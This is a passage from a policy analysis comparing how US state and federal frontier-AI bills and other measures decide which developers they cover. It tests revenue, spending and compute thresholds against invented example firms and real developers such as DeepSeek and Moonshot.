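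The RAISE Act counts affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory inside Google or Meta qualifies as large because of its parent's advertising sales, even if its own models earn nothing. The revenue test can therefore miss only independent laboratories with huge research budgets and little revenue, and most of those soon start selling something.

Revenue thresholds may cover developers too late. If Anthropic's annualised revenue grew at a constant percentage rate during 2024, from $87 million to $1 billion, its revenue for the calendar year was around $370 million. Under a rule based on the previous year's revenue, Anthropic would not have been a large developer at any time in 2025, when it was already competing with OpenAI for the best coding model. A test of $1 billion in research spending over three years would probably have covered Anthropic about a year earlier.

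Revenue has practical advantages. An auditor can confirm it without sorting research from customer service or tracing which experiment led to which model. Companies also have little reason to hold it down, since they would have to turn away customers, whereas they can relabel research without losing business. Sales are also some indication of exposure, because a model with many paying users has more chances to do harm. Finally, large developers can afford to support the regulator, and New York will divide the running costs of its new oversight office among them.

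But the law counts revenue from every kind of business. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training one general-purpose model above 10^26 FLOP, while a specialist with a better model and $400 million in sales would have only the lighter duties. It is reasonable to cover the supermarket chain, since it has trained a frontier model, but it is odd that its grocery sales affect how much it has to disclose.

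None of this affects Solo or Patchwork, whatever their revenue. Solo's model is too small to make it a frontier developer, and Patchwork has no frontier model. Both the June 2025 bill and the amended law start with the size of a single model and use the company-wide figure only to sort the developers that pass that test.

### The federal bill returns to spending

Illinois followed the same approach as California and New York in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. FPF found the definitions in the three state laws largely the same. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

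On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) confirms that the draft adopted the $500 million revenue test for large developers. It went further than the states by requiring a company to have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. Cloister would have had no duties as a frontier developer under the draft.

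Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of revenue. It is a large frontier developer if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A further tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, which must let a government-licensed organisation continuously assess whether their safety measures are adequate.

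The FRONTIER Act's sponsors give much the same reason for their choice as Andreessen Horowitz gives for the opposite one. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that tying coverage to large research investments spares smaller innovators from paperwork. But the investors consider a company small if it has few sales, while the sponsors mainly consider whether its research budget is modest.

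The FRONTIER Act defines spending broadly, as money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating any kind of AI, whether or not the company's accountants spread the cost over several years. That settles a question Ball's draft left open about how to treat companies that buy their chips instead of renting them. Because the total includes AI outside frontier research, such as fraud filters and demand forecasts, the Act comes close to an organisation-wide count in dollars for a company that has trained one very large model. Patchwork, whose compute alone costs about $2.2 billion a year, would easily meet the spending test but fall outside the Act because it has no model above 10^26 FLOP.

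Because the bill requires revenue as well as spending, Cloister would still not be a large developer, and would remain a frontier developer with the lighter duties. The bill's revenue test is much easier to meet than the states' test, since $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of $500 million. A laboratory with even a modest product would soon pass it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also restrict any frontier developer's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, though the government would first have to find out about the model.

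The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which protects small companies if 10^26 FLOP becomes cheap. However, some of the most capable models take less than 10^26 FLOP, a problem that Anthropic's disclosure has made more pressing, and only Congress could extend the bill to cover them.

Here is how the American texts compare in early December 2026.

| Text | Model test | Company test for the heavier duties | Status |
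|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, or distilled and above $5 million | More than $100 million spent on frontier models' final runs | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, amended | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
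| Illinois's SB 315 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Signed; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Above 10^26 FLOP, and revenue above $50 million | Revenue above $500 million | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act carries forward one part |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months | Before the House |

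The state tests may not last. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills approved by House committees had reached a full House vote. California could also revise its test. According to Gluck, the state's technology department may recommend new definitions to the legislature before January 1, 2027.

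### Covering companies by name

A government can also name specific companies instead of setting a threshold. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, works this way. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

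With a list, nobody has to count operations or define research. A list can include a developer whose models are all just under 10^26 FLOP and leave out a conglomerate with 500 harmless projects, so it could sort Solo and Patchwork correctly if someone in government knew what Solo was doing. But officials will think of the famous companies first, and a laboratory like Cloister may stay off the list because it keeps quiet. The accord's six companies don't include Safe Superintelligence, Amazon or Microsoft, though the last two both train general-purpose models. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company can also avoid them by not signing.

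New York will also have a public list of large frontier developers, because its oversight office must publish the names of those that have registered. Developers decide for themselves whether they have crossed the thresholds, and one that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a year of that penalty is less than 0.1% of revenue.

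## A large firm that runs many small AI projects

The FRONTIER Act counts a company's spending on every kind of AI, but only if the company has trained one very large model. Without that condition, the count would also cover large firms whose AI projects are all small and ordinary, which is the main objection to regulating organisations by their total research compute. Patchwork, an invented conglomerate, illustrates the problem with round numbers. Sundry, another invented firm, raises the same problem with less than a fifth of Patchwork's compute.

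### Twenty thousand chips and 400 projects

Sundry runs 20,000 H100 chips all year at 30% utilisation. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the firm's total is

20,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

The firm divides its chips equally among 400 projects. Each project gets 50 chips and uses about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so no single model can have used more than that. At $2 per chip-hour, each project costs about $876,000 a year, and all 400 together cost about $350 million.

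| What the law counts | Threshold | Sundry's figure | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model (California) | 10^26 FLOP | At most 4.7 × 10^23 | No, by a factor of more than 200 |
| Training compute of one model (EU) | 10^25 FLOP | At most 4.7 × 10^23 | No, by a factor of 21 |
| All research compute in a year | 10^26 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^26 | Yes, by 87% |
| Compute spending in a year | $1 billion | $350 million | No |
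| Compute spending over 36 months | $1 billion | $1.05 billion | Yes, by 5% |

The 36-month result could easily be reversed. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, Sundry's three-year bill would be $946 million. But Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that chip-hour prices had risen about 30% that year, and a 30% rise from $1.80 would take the bill to $1.23 billion for the same research. The total would also be higher if the law counted salaries. If compute is 64% of Sundry's research spending, as it may have been at OpenAI in 2024, the three-year total is about $1.6 billion.

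The count in FLOP also has a weakness, because it depends on utilisation. If Sundry's utilisation were below about 16%, which is plausible for a collection of small jobs, its yearly total would be less than 10^26 FLOP.

A legislator could exclude Sundry by raising the yearly threshold to, say, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That would still cover OpenAI's 2024 research, which probably took at least 10^27 FLOP. The higher threshold wouldn't exclude Patchwork, though, because Patchwork uses as much compute as the single-model laboratory Solo. Whether a higher threshold is enough therefore depends on how much compute real firms outside the frontier use.

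### Who uses AI chips outside the frontier laboratories

The five frontier laboratories with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chip companies had by then sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI's later estimates for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger figure and 51% of the smaller one. Their share was therefore likely below half, but this depends on how quickly data centres install their chips.

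Epoch AI doesn't fully break down the rest, but suggests that it includes smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and models for biology, robotics, audio, images and recommendations.

Recommendation systems are the best-documented case. By outside estimates, they used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. The ones behind Instagram's feed are large transformers, the same type of model that underlies chatbots. Half of the chips Meta owned at the end of 2025 would be about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, or 57 times Sundry's fleet. Most of that probably serves users, but if a tenth went to research, that tenth would come to about 10^27 FLOP a year at Sundry's utilisation. A law would cover Meta anyway, because it also has a frontier laboratory. The objection concerns a shop or video service that has a similar system but no such laboratory,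 and a threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP wouldn't exclude that kind of firm.

For other industries, Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measured the compute needed for some typical commercial and academic tasks, including recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures for biomedical research, transcribing customers' calls and detecting spam. Puri, a researcher at RAND, compared these with simulated attacks such as disinformation campaigns and voice-cloning fraud. Each legitimate task took more compute than any of the attacks, and ten chips of a model older than the H100 were enough for any one attack. Puri was warning against simply lowering the limits on access to compute, but the comparison also applies to Sundry. Neither its large total nor the small size of its projects is evidence of whether its work is dangerous.

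Trading firms and universities are harder to assess. A trading firm that trains models to forecast prices has good reason to keep the scale of its training private. A university may publish the size of a shared cluster, but many separate groups use it for their own research. Suppose 300 groups share 12,000 H100s, which would be a very large cluster for a university. At Sundry's utilisation, the cluster would perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP a year, but each group would use only about 3.7 × 10^23. A law would have to define the organisation as the group, the university or the body that runs the cluster.

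We can estimate very roughly how many organisations a yearly threshold of 10^26 might cover by mistake. At 30% utilisation, reaching it takes about 10,700 H100s. If 16 million were running, about 10 million were outside the five laboratories. If a tenth of those did research and were split equally among organisations just above the threshold, there would be about 90 of these organisations. The real number is probably smaller, because some organisations have far more chips than the threshold requires and others have too few. But Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, so even 30 extra firms would outnumber the firms the threshold is meant to cover.

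The number of ordinary firms above the threshold would also grow over time if the threshold stayed at 10^26. Epoch AI illustrates how OpenAI and Anthropic could go from 20% of the world's AI compute to about 80% in five years, if the world total tripled every year and theirs roughly quadrupled. Everyone else's share would fall to 20%, but the total would be 243 times as large, so their compute would still grow about sixtyfold. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, but even much slower growth would push many more ordinary firms above the threshold.

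### Published versions of the objection

Several authors have made parts of this objection. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and says it also makes the frontier category less meaningful. That criticism is about thresholds for single models, but it applies more strongly to Sundry, which has no model near the frontier. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists sparing universities among the advantages of per-model thresholds. An organisation-wide count could lose that advantage, because it adds up the compute used by many researchers.

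Warnings about company-level tests have mostly concerned the opposite error, failing to cover companies that matter. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) cautioned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, because they "may inadvertently ignore key players" (quoted in Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025).

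Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the objections that companies could split up their spending and that dangerous models could spread beyond the frontier, but they don't discuss a large firm with hundreds of small projects. They argue that a high spending threshold would spare small companies and save the government's limited expertise for the firms that need it. But Sundry isn't small, and an auditor who spent one working day on each of its projects would need more than a year and a half.

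Legislators could use exemptions and tiered requirements to exclude such a firm from rules based on an organisation-wide compute count. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues recommend pairing per-model compute thresholds with these same tools.

### Counting only research aimed at broad abilities

A purpose clause counts only research meant to produce AI with broad abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition contains one, and they say separately that their proposal doesn't deal with narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces. If all of Sundry's projects are narrow, its covered spending is zero.

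The regulator could reach that result without classifying all 400 projects. Excluding 20 of them would bring Sundry's three-year compute bill below $1 billion. If the law also counted salaries, and Sundry had OpenAI's ratio of compute to total research spending, the regulator would have to exclude 157. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP a year, it would have to exclude 187. An auditor could start with the most obviously narrow projects and stop once the remaining total fell below the threshold.

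Some projects would be hard to classify. A trading firm might train a model on news, company reports and recorded speech in many languages so that it could reason about anything that moves prices. The model's purpose would be to make money from trading, but it might well have broad abilities. A university group might study new ways of training general-purpose models, an aim similar to a frontier laboratory's, but use only tiny models in its research.

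The State Senate's March 2025 text of New York's original RAISE bill exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. That wording would exempt university research groups that share a cluster, but probably not commercial work that the university did there. It also wouldn't exempt a charity or government laboratory that ran a cluster for several universities, unless the law named such bodies too.

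A narrow project can also be dangerous. If one of Sundry's drug-discovery projects used all its compute to train a single model on genetic or protein sequences, it would use more than four times the 10^23 operations that the 2023 US executive order set as the threshold for biological models. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit specialised biological tools. Such tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many developers could reach the threshold, and their capabilities depend much more on the quality of their data. A purpose clause would exclude all such tools, leaving their risks to other rules.

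Maldonado points out that other laws already deal with many of the ordinary harms from Sundry's projects. Colorado and California regulate automated decision-making, and Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act. These laws apply to how a company uses a system, regardless of how much compute went into making it. A purpose clause therefore wouldn't leave Sundry free to discriminate with a hiring model.

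The main weakness of a purpose clause is that a laboratory could relabel its experiments as product development. Solo would find this hard to sustain because it makes only one general-purpose model. It would be easier for a company with hundreds of products, which could mix a few frontier projects in with the ordinary ones. A regulator might therefore prefer a numerical test.

### Leaving small projects out of the total

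A law could ignore any project below a minimum size. With a floor of 10^24 FLOP, Sundry's total would drop to zero, and nobody would have to judge what the projects are for. But most of a frontier laboratory's experiments may also be small, so the floor could exclude them too.

Solo used 8 × 10^25 of its 10^27 FLOP on the final run, 6 × 10^25 on synthetic data and 3 × 10^25 on safety tests. Suppose it used another 3 × 10^25 on one large failed run and the remaining 8 × 10^26 on 1,600 experiments of 5 × 10^23 each. Each experiment is then about the size of a Sundry project. A floor of 10^24 FLOP excludes all 1,600 experiments and lowers Solo's total by 80%, to 2 × 10^26.

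Solo would still be above a threshold of 10^26. But most of the compute still counted was used to develop one model, so the floor makes the organisation-wide count close to a per-model count. Solo could cut its total further, to 1.1 × 10^26, by generating its data and running its tests in batches smaller than 10^24. If it had also had no failed run, only its final run of 8 × 10^25 would count, and the law would no longer cover it.

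The result is worse in a year without a large run. If Solo spends the following year on 2,000 experiments of 5 × 10^23 FLOP each, it again uses 10^27, but its total with the floor is zero, the same as Sundry's. A lower floor wouldn't help. To count Solo's experiments and exclude Sundry's projects, it would have to lie between 4.7 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^23, and that gap exists only because of the figures invented for this example. The floor would also go out of date quickly, because Sundry's projects would pass 10^24 once they grew slightly more than twofold.

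Nobody outside the laboratories knows how large their experiments are, so the floor might remove much more or much less than 80% of a real laboratory's total. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on research compute other than final training runs. That would have paid for about 5,100 projects the size of Sundry's, or for far fewer large runs whose models OpenAI never released.

### Why small runs can matter at the frontier

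Size is a poor filter if small runs contribute a great deal to frontier models, and Epoch AI, writing with policy staff from Google DeepMind, gives evidence that they do. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 at its highest setting scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test, the scores were 50% and 95%. Training o1 to reason probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, although o1 also gained from running for longer before it answered.

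Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o was 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a tenth of that would be 10^24 to 5 × 10^24. One of the largest jumps in ability in recent years may therefore have needed a run only two to eleven times the size of a Sundry project. A floor of 10^25 FLOP would have excluded that run, and a floor of 10^24 might have too.

Reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, are another example. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward models and a "universal verifier" for gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Because of such cases, Epoch AI suggests that policymakers consider regulating organisations, which would avoid the need to define each kind of compute precisely. Epoch AI doesn't discuss how to treat a firm like Sundry.

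This evidence is a strong reason to count small runs in a laboratory's total. It doesn't show that small runs are enough to reach the frontier, because the reasoning training worked only when it started from a strong pre-trained model, which in o1's case had taken a large run. The experiments made that run more valuable, but they would probably have had little effect at a firm that had never done a large run.

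Small runs also have to build on each other. Solo's experiments all serve one family of models, so a better training method found in one can improve every later run. Sundry's work on its fraud filter doesn't improve its X-ray tool. A law could therefore treat all runs whose results feed into the same family of general-purpose models as one programme, and apply the size floor to their combined compute. Solo would have one programme of about 10^27 FLOP, and Sundry would have 400 programmes of 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP each.

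A company's records of shared model weights and data would help show which runs belong together. But all of Sundry's projects might use the same training software without forming one research programme, so the regulator would again have to judge what a run was for, which a size floor was supposed to avoid.

### Requiring at least one large run

A law could instead count every run but apply only to companies that have trained at least one large model. Solo's final run would bring it under the law, so all its experiments would count, while Sundry would be exempt.

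The American laws already have this condition, but set it at 10^26 FLOP. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, "frontier developer" should apply to developers themselves at the frontier, and the "large" category to those that are also well resourced. At that threshold, the condition excludes Sundry by a wide margin, but it also excludes Solo.

If the company's total is the main test for identifying frontier developers, the required run can be much smaller. Sundry's largest possible run is 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP and Solo's final run is 8 × 10^25, so a requirement of 10^25 falls between them. The two standard ways of estimating training compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which matters little when neither company is close to the requirement. Anthropic's 2026 framework also pairs a 10^25 requirement with company-level tests, although it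 measures the company's total in dollars.

The large run would have to be for a general-purpose model. Otherwise, a shop that trained one recommendation system with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would meet the condition, and all its small projects would count. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, limits its condition to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This brings back part of the purpose clause, but the regulator needs to apply it only to the company's few largest models.

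The wording should also count past runs. The FRONTIER Act applies to a company that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, so a year without a large run doesn't release the company from its duties. If a 10^25 requirement were worded this way, Solo would stay covered during its year of 2,000 experiments, whereas a rule based only on the current year's runs would exempt it.

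A laboratory could still reach the frontier using only training runs below 10^25 FLOP, and the condition would then exempt it however much compute it used for experiments. This gap would matter less than the one left by a 10^26 threshold, but it could widen as training becomes more efficient.

### Measuring how concentrated the compute is

A regulator could also look at how evenly a company divides its compute. Competition authorities do something similar with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. Applied to compute, the index is

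H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is one run's or project's share of the company's total. Dividing 1 by H gives the "effective number" of projects, which is the number of equal projects that would produce the same index.

Sundry has 400 projects with 0.25% each, so H is 0.0025 and the effective number is 400. Solo has one item of 8%, one of 6%, two of 3% and 1,600 experiments of 0.05% each. Its index is

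0.0064 + 0.0036 + 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.0004 = 0.0122,

which gives an effective number of 82. The measure therefore picks out Solo as the more concentrated of the two.

This measure fails in other cases. In its year of 2,000 equal experiments, Solo has an effective number of 2,000 and looks far more scattered than Sundry. A shop that uses half its compute to train one recommendation system has an effective number of no more than 4, so it looks much more like a frontier laboratory than Solo ever does. Companies could also change the result by splitting or merging jobs in their records, without changing the research.

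A simpler version would require the largest run to take at least 5% of the company's research compute. GPT-4.5's final run probably took about 8% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so OpenAI would have met this requirement. But a run that cost the same would make up only 1.6% of the $25 billion that OpenAI may spend on research compute in 2026. To reach 5%, the largest run would have to cost $1.25 billion. The test could exempt a laboratory because it had expanded its other research, even though an organisation-wide count is meant to include that research.

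Concentration may still help inspectors decide what to examine. If a firm that had always run hundreds of equally sized projects suddenly put a third of its compute into one, a regulator would have good reason to ask why.

### Starting with a notice

A legislator could also accept that the count will cover Sundry and keep the first duties light, using the total only as the kind of initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. One of their precedents is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and does a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

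A company that reaches 10^26 FLOP a year could send the regulator a short notice giving its total compute, the size of its largest run and whether any project involves general-purpose models. If this cost Sundry $100,000 a year, that would equal about 0.03% of its compute bill. Safety frameworks and audits would apply only to companies that also met a stricter test, such as a general-purpose run above 10^25 FLOP. The notices would give the regulator an initial list of companies, but wouldn't be enough to show which ones are at the frontier.

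The FRONTIER Act already has tiers, which its co-sponsor Scott Franklin defends on the grounds that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But every tier requires a model above 10^26 FLOP, so none covers a company that spreads a lot of compute across many small runs.

The bill also requires officials to set thresholds that cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude other developers, and to review those thresholds at least every two years. The reviews would help if a threshold turned out to cover dozens of firms like Sundry, but raising it for everyone might also exempt a laboratory. The EU's approach, which lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk, would suit Sundry better. The firm could submit a list of its projects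 once and receive an exemption that lasted until it planned a large general-purpose run.

A notice from Sundry would have some value even if all its present work is harmless, because the firm could change direction quickly. At the same utilisation, its whole fleet could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days and one of 10^26 in about 195. Chips that work well for 400 separate projects may not have fast enough connections to train one model together. But Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes how developers are learning to spread a single run over several data centres, so scattered chips are becoming less of an obstacle. With the notice, the regulator would know about Sundry's capacity before the firm decided to use it for a large run.

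## DeepSeek and other capable developers with small budgets

A threshold high enough to leave out a firm like Sundry may also leave out a developer that builds a strong model cheaply. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in May 2023. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which performed nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives V3 a composite test score of 94.1 and GPT-4o a score of 95.5. DeepSeek said V3 cost less than $6 million to train.

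### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the parameter-based formula gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours and prices them at $2 each.

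| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

These figures are plausible. At full 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the run needed only a third of that speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours from general scaling formulas. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which attributes the difference to DeepSeek's better algorithms. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore covers Llama but misses DeepSeek's model.

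The $5.6 million excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and its ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove part of a design to see what difference it makes. It also seems to exclude the training of one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models. V3 learned from that model's outputs during post-training, and 5,000 chip-hours would hardly have been enough to train that model as well.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, similarly had a cost of $4.6 million reported for its Kimi K2 Thinking model. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the number wasn't official and the true cost was hard to quantify because much of it was research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

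### DeepSeek's chips

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total computing capacity comes from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*. In January 2025 they believed the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the others were probably H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research.

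The 20,000 faster chips alone equal Sundry's whole fleet, which performs 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year. V3's final run would be less than 2% of that amount. Outsiders don't know how much of its fleet DeepSeek used for research. If it used half of those 20,000 chips, its research total was just under 10^26 FLOP a year, so an organisation-wide threshold at that level might or might not have covered it. But a threshold low enough to be certain to cover DeepSeek would also have covered Sundry.

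A yearly spending threshold of $1 billion would probably have missed DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues estimate that its servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. If both sums cover four years, the servers cost about $640 million a year for all uses, or $1.9 billion over three years. Ball's draft bill has a threshold of $1 billion over 36 months, so it would eventually have covered DeepSeek if slightly more than half the money went to frontier research. The estimate is almost two years old, and DeepSeek may have many more chips today.

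### Kimi K3 and its rivals in 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the strongest Chinese model that anyone can download. It is a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The programmer and blogger Willison reports that it scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index when it came out in October. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53.

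We can estimate the pre-training compute of several Chinese models from their published sizes. The figures for the two Moonshot models come from *Kimi K2* (2025) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. Those for Z.ai's low-cost GLM-5.3-Flash come from 李 (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. We assume that K3 was trained on the same number of tokens as GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
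|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | 18 billion | About 30 trillion | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10^25 |

K3 is probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which it would pass at about 16 trillion training tokens, barely more than Moonshot AI used for K2. It would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP in pre-training. Post-training could add a good deal, but K3 is probably still below the American thresholds. Moonshot puts K3's overall scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's, so K2's methods would need about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match the assumed run.

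Moonshot held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) at the end of 2025 and had raised about $3 billion more by May, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI's IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*. In July it was seeking two further rounds, the second at a valuation of up to $50 billion (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*). Moonshot could therefore afford more than $1 billion of research a year, but its fundraising doesn't show how much it spends. A revenue test like California's would probably have missed it, since its annual recurring revenue was just over $200 million when it raised money in May (Fortune, 2026).

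MiniMax and Z.ai are listed companies, so they publish their research spending. MiniMax spent $297 million in the first half of 2026, according to 卜 (2026), in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan, or almost $300 million. These figures include salaries and all other research spending. In the same six months, Anthropic spent about 15 times as much on research compute alone.

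### California's four kinds of threshold

DeepSeek became a standard argument against regulating companies by size partly because of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024. In the June 2025 final version, Chayes and colleagues divide thresholds into four kinds and give a precedent for each.

| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Precedent |
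|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Businesses with up to 10 employees needn't keep certain injury logs |
| Cost-level | Compute used to train a model | Plants need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act applies extra duties from 45 million users |

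They generally advise choosing the kind of measure that matches the law's purpose. For instance, a law meant to spare start-ups could count employees, while one against misuse could test what models can do.

One argument against developer-level thresholds is that they could miss small organisations such as DeepSeek, which built an influential and potentially risky model. Anthropic and OpenAI may also look small by head count. Another argument is that the same thresholds could cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

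Chayes and colleagues consider training compute perhaps the most attractive cost-level measure, because dataset sizes and prices are hard to compare between developers. But they would not use it alone, and they conclude that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as a cheap initial filter.

Arnold and Bernardo agreed with the draft on this point, provided that the law combines compute with other measures. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments as personal opinions. They favour compute because models with more training compute tend to do better at any given amount of inference. They also expect the models trained with the most compute to be the most likely to develop unexpected abilities.

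But DeepSeek-V3 is also a counterexample to per-model thresholds, since even the EU would have to lower its threshold by two-thirds to cover it. DeepSeek is a much stronger argument against counting employees than against counting research compute, because Patel and colleagues estimate that it had only about 150 employees but tens of thousands of advanced chips. The California warning is about customary measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry works, and a count of research compute doesn't have that fault.

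### Lowering the threshold to reach MiniMax and Z.ai

The filings show that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million over four quarters. A yearly threshold of $1 billion is about seven times MiniMax's spending and nearly five times Z.ai's. To cover both, the threshold would have to fall to about $140 million, which is enough to pay for 8,000 H100s all year at $2 per chip-hour.

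Sundry, at $350 million, would be far above that threshold. Suppose again that a tenth of the 10 million or so H100-equivalents outside the five largest laboratories do research. Those chips could supply at most about 17 organisations at the $1 billion level, but 125 at $140 million. A purpose clause would exempt most of the ordinary firms among them, but not a start-up that spends $150 million on a general-purpose model and gets a mediocre one. That can happen because research spending at this level is a poor guide to the model's quality.

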